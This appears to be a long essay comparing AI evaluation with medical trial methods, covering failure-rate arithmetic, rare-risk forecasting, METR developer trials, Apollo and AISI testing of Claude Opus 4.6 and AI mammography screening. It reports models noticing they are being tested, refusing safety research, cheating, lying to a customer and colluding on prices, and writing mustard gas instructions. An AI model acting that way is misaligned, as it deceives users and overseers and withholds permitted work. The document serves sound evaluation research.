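New versions can behave quite differently from old ones. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than Fable 5.1 on the same task, so a company that had tested only the older version would have overestimated cheating in the newer one. It is also possible to wrongly apply a new version's results to an older one. Good results for the second version of Epic's sepsis model did not apply to patients in hospitals that were still using the first.

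The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Most products have a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. If a company adds an instruction to keep answers short, the model may start leaving out warnings about side effects. Changes to the model's tools matter at least as much. For example, a model that could previously only draft emails can send one to the wrong person once it has access to an email account.

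Users also bring new tasks as they learn what a system can do. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant makes a mistake in 1% of the letters it summarises and 8% of its answers about drug doses. In January, 5% of requests are about doses and the rest are for letter summaries, so the overall error rate is 1.35%. By June, staff have come to trust the assistant and 40% of requests are about doses, which raises the error rate to 3.8% even though the model hasn't changed.

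Trust can make this worse if people check less. If staff caught 80% of the mistakes in January and catch 50% in June, the share of requests with an uncaught mistake rises about sevenfold, from 0.27% to 1.9%. This is the same worry as with the Polish doctors, but a test of the model alone would show no change.

Trial results can also go out of date, as may have happened with longer anti-clotting treatment when doctors moved to newer stents. That change took years, and medical researchers could see it coming. But the supplier of a hospital's AI product can change the system prompt in a day, and the hospital may not know.

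AI testers have one advantage here because they can rerun a benchmark overnight, whereas repeating a trial takes years. Rerunning the benchmark will reveal a change in the model, but the new score will be as misleading as the old one if its tasks no longer resemble what people ask for.

### The rule of three

A test covers a limited number of cases as well as a limited period. When it finds no failures, a simple calculation shows how common they could still be.

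Suppose each conversation has the same probability p of a failure, and the conversations are independent. The chance of getting through n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and:

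p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n independent cases would have had a better than 95% chance of showing at least one failure.

A developer that runs 3,000 test conversations without a failure can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if people have 10 million conversations a day with the product, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

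The true upper limit is usually higher, because the rule holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and the tester notices every failure. If the program that grades the answers detects only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 20,000 a day. If the 3,000 conversations are really 100 prompts, each reworded 30 times, they may provide little more information than 100 conversations would, and the upper limit could be as high as 3%. If the model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, no number of failure-free test conversations can establish an upper limit on how often it fails in use.

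Language models are also hard to test because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When they had Llama-3.1-8B pick the most likely next word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Most of those requests may be unlikely to produce a harmful answer on any single attempt, but a person who wants one can keep asking, and testing each request only once will miss this risk.

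Drug regulators face the same arithmetic. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in 1 patient in 1,000. If 10 million people then took the drug, that would be 10,000 cases. A trial large enough to exclude this risk would delay a useful treatment for years. Regulators therefore approve a drug on the evidence they have, continue to collect reports of harm, and can add a warning or withdraw the drug. They also watch for harms that take years to develop or that occur in people the trials excluded.

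Reports of harm are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were exposed. Lin, Guo and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). A company with more crashes may simply have driven further or on busier roads. Serious crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, then by the rule of three a self-driving fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one before we could be 95% confident that it was no more dangerous.

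### Forecasting failures that no one has seen

Developers can't run 30 million test conversations for every kind of failure, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare risks from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method that uses near misses.

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if the model refuses every time they try it. Some prompts are much more likely to produce one than others. The researchers take the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, measure how quickly the risk rises from the common prompts to the rarest, and assume it keeps rising in the same way.

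Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts and never seen a harmful answer would then know to expect some in wider use. The method plots the rarity of each prompt against a transformed version of its risk, −log(−log p), and extends a straight line through the ten highest points.

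The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The difference matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release something dangerous. But a factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 failures a day could mean anything from 10 to 1,000.

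Jones and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas a real product may receive millions of times as many. Most of their tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence because this is quick to compute, but a model could express the same information in many ways. They also assumed that people would send the same kinds of prompt after release as in the test.

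That last assumption seems to matter a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a sample of 250 prompts led to a forecast about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050.

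They identify two ways this can happen. The risk may rise faster among rare prompts than the straight line predicts, or the sample may lack a rare kind of prompt altogether. If one prompt in 300 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works, a sample of 50 will probably contain none, and testers could not infer the trick from the other prompts. Real users are varied enough for this to be likely. In the main experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model generated all the prompts about a substance from the same instructions, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts. The method therefore probably works better for a narrow, well-defined risk than for everything that millions of people might type.

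Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, the training cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 and also made the models safer. But they used small models and mostly artificial tasks, and they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

Angell and colleagues improve a different step, the estimate of how risky each prompt is. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, collect some of those answers, and then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, the original gives them about 1 time in 10,000. This method required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original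 model repeatedly. The estimates also helped to predict the average and worst risk on prompts the researchers had held back. But even innocent rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to a model's internals. It searches in stages for prompts that produce increasingly extreme behaviour, such as extremely long answers, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Three stages with a 10% chance each give an overall probability of 1 in 1,000. The result depends heavily on the starting prompts, and the paper states that it does not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use. All of these methods make rare failures easier to measure, but evaluators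 still have to know what people will ask.

### When millions of people start at once

Medicine and AI differ greatly in speed, but the comparison works well for rare harms, because the rule of three applies equally to patients and conversations. It also works for gradual change, since a clinic's routine and a user's habits can both drift away from what a test measured.

A new drug usually reaches patients over years, as doctors learn about it and health services agree to pay. AI products can spread much faster. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, and that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026. Most of the studies Stirman and colleagues reviewed assessed programmes at least two years after they began. A study of an AI model on that timetable would probably describe a product its developer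 had already replaced.

One benefit of fast adoption is that rare failures appear sooner. If a drug harms one patient in a million and 100,000 people start taking it each year, the first case may take a decade to appear. If an AI product fails once in a million conversations and people have 10 million a day, there will be about ten failures on the first day. A developer that notices them can change the product for everyone within hours, unless it has published the model for people to run on their own computers.

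But having more users can't replace time when the harm builds up slowly. Observing ten million people use an AI system for a day will not show what three years of use does to one person's skills. Rapid adoption also makes such effects harder to study, because researchers need to compare users with people who have not used the technology. Budzyń and colleagues could look back at three months when none of the doctors had AI. If nearly every doctor trains with AI from the start, later researchers will have no such period.

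## Deciding whether an AI evaluation is worth running

A test may not be worth running if it is likely to mislead or if nobody will act on it. According to Murray and colleagues, health researchers have reason to stop a trial before it starts if people are unlikely to use the treatment or if the trial's own procedures are unlikely to work. They wrote only about health care, so applying these criteria to AI is an extrapolation. The criterion about use suits some AI evaluations and fails badly for others, but the one about procedures suits nearly all of them.

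### Tests of a claimed benefit

Consider a hospital with 200 doctors that might buy an AI assistant to draft discharge letters. If the assistant works, it will save each doctor who uses it 100 hours a year, worth £50 an hour. The hospital will buy it only if a trial costing £150,000 shows that it works. If every doctor would use it, a successful trial could lead to savings of £1 million a year. If only 20 doctors would keep using it, the savings would be at most £100,000 a year, less than the cost of the trial.

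The hospital can estimate uptake by asking the questions that Murray and colleagues ask about a health technology. Do the doctors see a need for the assistant? Does checking a draft take longer than writing the letter? Will anyone tell them if a letter misleads a GP? If the answers are discouraging, the supplier should try redesigning the assistant before the hospital gives up on the trial. Redesign is often easier with software than with a clinical service, since a supplier may be able to move the assistant into the patient record in a few weeks.

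The first gate matters most for expensive tests. A benchmark that runs overnight may cost less than the interviews needed to predict uptake, so the hospital might as well run it. The trial could also be well worth running if 30 other hospitals would act on the result, although no single hospital would have much reason to pay for it.

### Dangerous capabilities

Low uptake is no protection against a dangerous capability, because one determined user may be enough to cause great harm. Suppose a company expects a million scientists to use its new biology model and each to gain £50 a year from it, but only 1,000 take it up. The yearly benefit falls from £50 million to £50,000, so a £1 million trial of that benefit would have been a poor investment. But one of the 1,000 users wants to start an epidemic. The model raises that person's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and an epidemic would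 cost £10 billion. The expected loss is:

people who try × rise in each person's chance of success × cost of an epidemic

The loss comes to 1 × 0.01 × £10 billion, or £100 million. It would be the same if the other 999,000 scientists had also used the model. A £1 million test with a 5% chance of leading the company to prevent this loss would be worth £5 million.

Poor uptake might reduce the risk of misuse a little if potential attackers never hear of the model, but someone who wants help with a weapon will probably search harder than an ordinary customer. An attacker also doesn't need the model to become routine, because they may need it for only a few weeks and no manager has to keep paying for it.

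Murray and colleagues make an exception at the first gate for treatments with a large potential benefit. A similar exception for large potential harms would let through almost every serious test of a dangerous capability, so evaluators would have to choose between tests on other grounds, such as how bad the harm could be and how plausible it is.

Harms from ordinary mistakes grow with use. An assistant that gives a wrong drug dose in one answer in 1,000 will do less damage if doctors rarely consult it. But the number of users can be a poor guide to harm. A model that sabotaged safety research inside the company that built it could do serious harm with only a few dozen users.

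### Why misuse tests use favourable conditions

A capability evaluation for misuse should estimate the most a skilled person could do with a model. Suppose ten testers use a model to try to break into a practice network. Nine of them succeed in 2% of attempts. The other has built a better tool around the model and succeeds in 60%. The average is about 8%, which might be a sensible forecast for a company whose ordinary staff will use the model to check its own defences. An official worried about crime should focus more on the 60%, because criminals could build or copy such a tool.

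Testers therefore give the model good prompts and software, and sometimes remove its safeguards, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Most customers will never use a model in that state, but attackers may find a way round the safeguards, so it is useful to know what the model can do without them.

A failure under favourable conditions is more informative than a success. If a model can't complete a dangerous task with expert help, a beginner is unlikely to complete it with the same model. A success shows only that the danger is possible. It therefore makes sense to start with a cheap test under favourable conditions and run a more expensive trial with real people only if the model succeeds. The laboratory trial, for example, came after strong results on written tests.

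That trial seems to have been worth running, even though its main result was very uncertain. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also showed how well beginners do without AI, which people had disagreed about, so researchers will have a baseline for comparison if a later trial finds that AI raises success by, say, 15 percentage points.

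Testers can still underestimate a model's best performance if they have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. The problem may be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

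### Products that people already use

The first gate assumes that nobody yet knows whether people will use a technology. But general-purpose AI is often in wide use before anyone has properly evaluated its effects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem in programming, where AI tools had been widely adopted but researchers had done little to study their effects on real work.

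Technical workers have adopted coding agents quickly. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. On average, they had been using coding agents for only seven months. The sample probably overstates use among technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

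Once a product is in routine use, the answer to the first gate's question is obviously yes, but routine use doesn't show that the product does any good. An evaluation can still help an employer decide which product to buy, which tasks to allow and how much checking to require. By then, though, the evaluation may be harder to run, because few people will agree to go without the product for a comparison.

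### An evaluator that declined to judge

The second gate concerns the test's procedures, so it applies to AI with little change. The test has to be feasible, and its result has to depend on what evaluators want to know. As Heidari and colleagues point out, people who rely on safety benchmarks assume that a model's behaviour in a test is informative about its behaviour in use. If a safe model and a dangerous one would behave equally well in a test, we can't tell from a good result which one we have.

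Apollo Research faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked Apollo to look for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with the developer's intentions, and published Apollo's conclusions in the model's system card. Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment but observed "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", which means the model often said it was being tested.

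Apollo "decided to not provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6" because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time. It added that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Without that statement, Anthropic or its customers could have cited the preliminary tests as evidence that the model was aligned.

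This is close to what Murray and colleagues recommend at the second gate, except that Apollo had to begin testing to discover the problem, so its preliminary tests worked like a pilot study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a more deliberate pilot, which gave its researchers lessons about designing and running such a trial.

AISI, the UK government body, reached a different decision about the same model. Its staff spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. But when AISI asked it directly which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

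AISI reported finding no sabotage, but warned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or might have recognised the tests and behaved differently. Apollo and AISI used different tests, so their decisions do not necessarily conflict. An evaluator has to apply the second gate to a particular test of a particular model, so Apollo's decision does not show that Opus 4.6 was impossible to test.

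Anthropic released the model based on other evidence. METR (2026) lists this evidence in its review of the company's sabotage risk report: simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. The simulated scenarios may have had the same weakness as Apollo's tests. Monitoring of pilot use is less exposed to this weakness because the model was doing real work, but a short pilot can easily miss rare behaviour.

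Such tests are probably harder to interpret with newer models. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's trials with software developers ran into a more practical problem, which was that people did not want to be in the comparison group.

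In the first trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each one, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. They finalised the tasks before this random assignment, so developers could not appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

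Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tools dated from February to June 2025, so the result describes older tools, but it remains good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI is helping them.

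METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers relied on coding agents, and more of them refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

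Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on five of them and by 50% on the other five, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer keeps four of the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining six is about 17%. Randomisation can't correct this because it only applies to the tasks that enter the trial.

Murray and colleagues had warned that medical trials have the same difficulty when they withhold a routine service. METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably mattered too. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made task times hard to measure.

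METR (2026) announced in February that it would change its trial's design. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected a large saving. This supports METR's view that the trial understated the benefit because developers had held back tasks of that kind.

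The table shows how METR's estimates have changed along with its methods. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | AI allowed or forbidden | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| Trial, late 2025, original developers | AI allowed or forbidden | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Trial, late 2025, new developers | AI allowed or forbidden | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
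| Survey, early 2026 | Workers' own estimates of the effect of AI | Median of 3 times the speed, and 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Newer or older AI model | 1.8 times the speed |

The survey's figures for value are lower than its figure for speed, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Both may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

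METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the most recent design. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The design didn't require anyone to give up AI or allow anyone to choose an easier task. But the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and it covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

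METR has redesigned its procedures, as Murray and colleagues advise, but it has also had to change the question. The original question may become too expensive to answer by trial. If AI lets a developer finish in one hour what would otherwise take ten, each task in the comparison group costs ten times as much as one in the AI group.

A practicable test can also give outsiders little to check. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely largely on METR's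 judgement.

Another practical obstacle, Righetti argues, is that long, rigorous trials do not fit companies' release schedules. Righetti recommends running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmarks can be trusted. In the same note, which GovAI summarises in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti describes a shortage of skilled people, especially to manage operations, as a bigger barrier than money.

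### When a weak test is better than none

Allowing evaluators to cancel tests could give developers an excuse to release models without evidence, and a company in a hurry has a reason to judge a test unworkable. The risk is greater than in medicine because an AI company that abandons a test may still release the model, whereas a drug company that abandons its trials normally can't sell the drug.

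Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release that model, but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably reach the right decision about Opus 5. This is one commentator's opinion, but Apollo's decision gives it some support. If several evaluators in turn conclude that they can't judge a model, and the company releases it each time, the second gate will have protected the quality of the evidence without protecting the people the model affects.

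One safeguard is to keep the decision to cancel a test separate from the decision to release the model. If a test can't resolve a safety question, the developer still has to find other evidence or restrict the model's use. It also helps if the people who cancel the test gain nothing from the release.

Weak tests can also catch gross failures. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business, mainly to measure its ability. The model colluded on prices and lied to a customer about a refund. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, and it may have treated the exercise as a game, so the result does not show how often it would lie in a real business. The result was still a good reason for Anthropic to warn developers about giving the model such instructions.

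In another case, the model was operating ordinary computer programs in a small pilot when it put detailed instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. Anthropic concluded that the model's safety training probably worked less well in that setting.

AISI's sabotage tests also revealed that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced these refusals and tried to fix them. In its own test, the refusal rate fell from about 60% to 14% with Opus 4.6. If AISI had cancelled its tests because they could not rule out sabotage, Anthropic might have learned of the refusals much later.

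A clean result from a weak test is much less useful than one from a strong test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A strong test would reveal the flaw nine times out of ten, so a clean result would reduce the chance to about 1%. A weak test would reveal it only two times out of ten, so a clean result would leave a chance of about 8%. The weak test does harm if people trust its clean result as much as they would trust one from the strong test.

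Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating what they did not test. In the summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, METR says that it examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic and that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. Readers can therefore tell that the summary is not a general safety certificate.

To compare the cost of wrongly cancelling a test with that of running a misleading one, suppose the flaw would do £100 million of damage after release but cost £5 million to repair beforehand. The developer could also restrict who uses the model, which would lose £3 million in sales and prevent 80% of the damage. The table leaves out the cost of the tests and assumes they raise no false alarms.

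| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Releases without a test or restrictions | £10 million |
| Releases without a test, but with restrictions | £5 million |
| Runs the weak test and releases without restrictions | £8.1 million |
| Runs the weak test and releases with restrictions | £4.7 million |
| Runs the strong test and releases without restrictions | about £1.5 million |

Wrongly cancelling the strong test costs about £8.5 million if the developer then releases the model without restrictions, but £3.5 million if it adds them. A misleading weak test costs £3.1 million if a cautious developer drops the restrictions because of it. The same test saves £1.9 million if the developer would never have added restrictions, because it sometimes finds the flaw.

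Whether it is worse to cancel a good test or run a weak one therefore depends largely on what the developer would do without a test. When the developer would release the model anyway, as is usual in AI, cancelling a good test is probably the worse mistake, and even a weak test may be worth running. A developer that has only a weak test should run it and keep the restrictions, although commercial pressure will make them hard to keep once the test finds no problems.

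## Test designs closer to routine use and how well they predict

Evaluators can also try to make the test more like ordinary use, and health researchers have several ways to do this. In 2026 OpenAI published a method with the same aim for language models and compared the method's forecasts with what the models did after release.

### Building ordinary care into a trial

PRECIS-2 is a scale for describing how explanatory or pragmatic a trial is. *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* explains that it covers nine features. Three concern who takes part and where: entry criteria, recruitment and setting. Three concern the treatment: the expertise and resources behind it, how much freedom staff have in delivering it, and how strictly researchers make participants follow it. The last three are follow-up, the main outcome and the analysis. Researchers score each feature from 1 (ideal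 conditions) to 5 (usual care) and can plot the scores on a wheel to see where the trial departs from ordinary practice.

The scores for individual features are more useful than their average. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* applied the scale, with one extra feature, to 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss. The average score was 2.93, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. But the trials scored 3.86 for organisation and 2.28 for entry criteria, which means their resources were fairly ordinary but their patients were rather unusual. Among the trials of the back pain tool, STarT Back would score low for organisation because a research clinic assessed every patient, while MATCH and TARGET would score much higher.

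Trial teams can use the scale while they can still change the design. *Framing the conversation* describes a project that collected scores at two points to see whether the scores reflected such changes. But none of the nine features covers whether a clinic could keep the service going once the trial ends, so a trial could score 5 on all of them and still test something that nobody will continue.

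Hybrid designs come closer to that question, because they measure a treatment's effect and its delivery in the same study. *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* describes the three types that Curran and colleagues proposed in 2012. For a service that lends patients blood pressure monitors, a type 1 study would mainly test whether the service lowers blood pressure, but would also ask nurses what made it hard to run. A type 3 study would mainly compare ways of getting clinics to use the service, such as two kinds of training, while also recording blood pressure. A type 2 study would give both questions equal weight.

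Measuring both helps to explain a disappointing result. If blood pressure doesn't fall, the researchers can see whether the monitors failed to help or went unused. *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* adds that better delivery does not guarantee better health, and that a treatment may lose some of its benefit (a "voltage drop") when it moves from a trial to ordinary clinics, even if staff deliver it as planned. *Effectiveness-implementation hybrid designs* recommends hybrid designs for treatments that carry minimal risk and already have at least indirect evidence of benefit, since it would be unwise to work on spreading a treatment that might be dangerous.

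Health services often introduce a new service in stages, and a *stepped-wedge trial* makes use of this. Suppose 12 clinics will all get the monitors within a year. The researchers put the clinics in random order, and three start every three months. Until the last group starts, the researchers can compare clinics that have the monitors with clinics that are still waiting. Every clinic eventually gets the monitors, so managers may be more willing to take part than in a trial that leaves half the clinics without them.

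Because more clinics have the service later in the year, anything else that changes over the year can look like an effect of the service. If doctors start to prescribe a better drug and blood pressure falls by two points everywhere as a result, a simple comparison of results with and without monitors will overstate the monitors' effect by part of that fall. Researchers therefore have to adjust for the date. They also have to consider how long each clinic has had the service, because staff may get better at using it or tire of it. A company could use the same design to introduce an AI assistant one office at a time, but it would have to start before staff were using similar tools on their own.

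### A randomised trial inside a screening programme

The MASAI trial tested an AI system under close to ordinary conditions in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The women would have noticed no difference in their screening.

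In the trial's earlier results, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, since some of them would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which tend to be more aggressive. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

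*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI narrowly passed.

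Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, with 82 missed with AI support and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial supports the more modest conclusion that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. Most of this rise follows from the extra cancers found at screening, so it is not stronger evidence than the interval cancers. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. The trial also does not show whether fewer women will die. There was one fewer interval cancer for roughly every seven extra cancers that radiologists found with AI. Many of the other extra cancers would probably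 have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

### What routine screening has found

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 460,000 women screened at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a different AI system. When they used AI, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

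Those figures depend on a statistical adjustment. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of 8% instead of 18%. The software had classed 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, but only 53% of the rest, which suggests that radiologists used it more for easy cases. Correcting for this is reasonable, but the size of the benefit then depends on how well the correction worked. More than half of the extra cancers had not spread beyond the milk ducts and might never have done so. Vara, which makes the software, employs at least one of the authors.

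In Denmark's Capital Region, researchers compared screening before and after clinics introduced AI. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by a third and that the share of women who had a false alarm fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Increase |
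|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Random assignment | 5.0 | 6.4 | 29% |
| Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 18% |
| Denmark | Before and after AI | 7.0 | 8.2 | 17% |

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn against relying on studies without randomisation. They combined five such studies and found an average increase of 22%, compared with 13% in three more rigorous trials, and suspect that differences between the groups explain the higher figure. The warning is fair, but this comparison does not support it very well. They advise against using the 13% because the three trials tested different things, and MASAI, the only one that randomised women, found a larger increase than the routine programmes.

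So far, MASAI's results have held up much better in routine screening than the back pain tool's results did in ordinary American clinics. A likely reason is that the AI reduces the workload of radiologists, who are in short supply, while the back pain tool gave busy staff an extra task. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening and that it is "a rather low bar to get started".

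Other tests have been more demanding. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a study that ran an AI system on a British programme's past mammograms. At the manufacturer's recommended setting, the AI would have called back 48.3% of women. After the researchers adjusted the setting to local conditions, the recall rate fell to 13.0%. The rate roughly tripled on mammograms taken after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although the AI was unchanged. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's system. It did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, but needed a new setting when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care.

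MASAI tested one AI system in one country's programme, so such local checks are still needed. A trial in England will add evidence from another health system. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million study of nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

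### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Running an AI system in the background on live cases shows how it handles real work before anyone depends on it. A chatbot is harder to test this way because each user's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, gets round part of this problem by testing one answer at a time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

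1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades the answers against a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of answers with each fault is the forecast for that fault.
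5. After release, the same grading model checks a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

The first step addresses unrepresentative tasks by using prompts that people actually typed. The last step is unusual because developers seldom publish forecasts that later data could prove wrong.

On a scale like PRECIS-2, the method would score close to 5 for entry criteria and close to 1 for follow-up, because it ends after a single answer.

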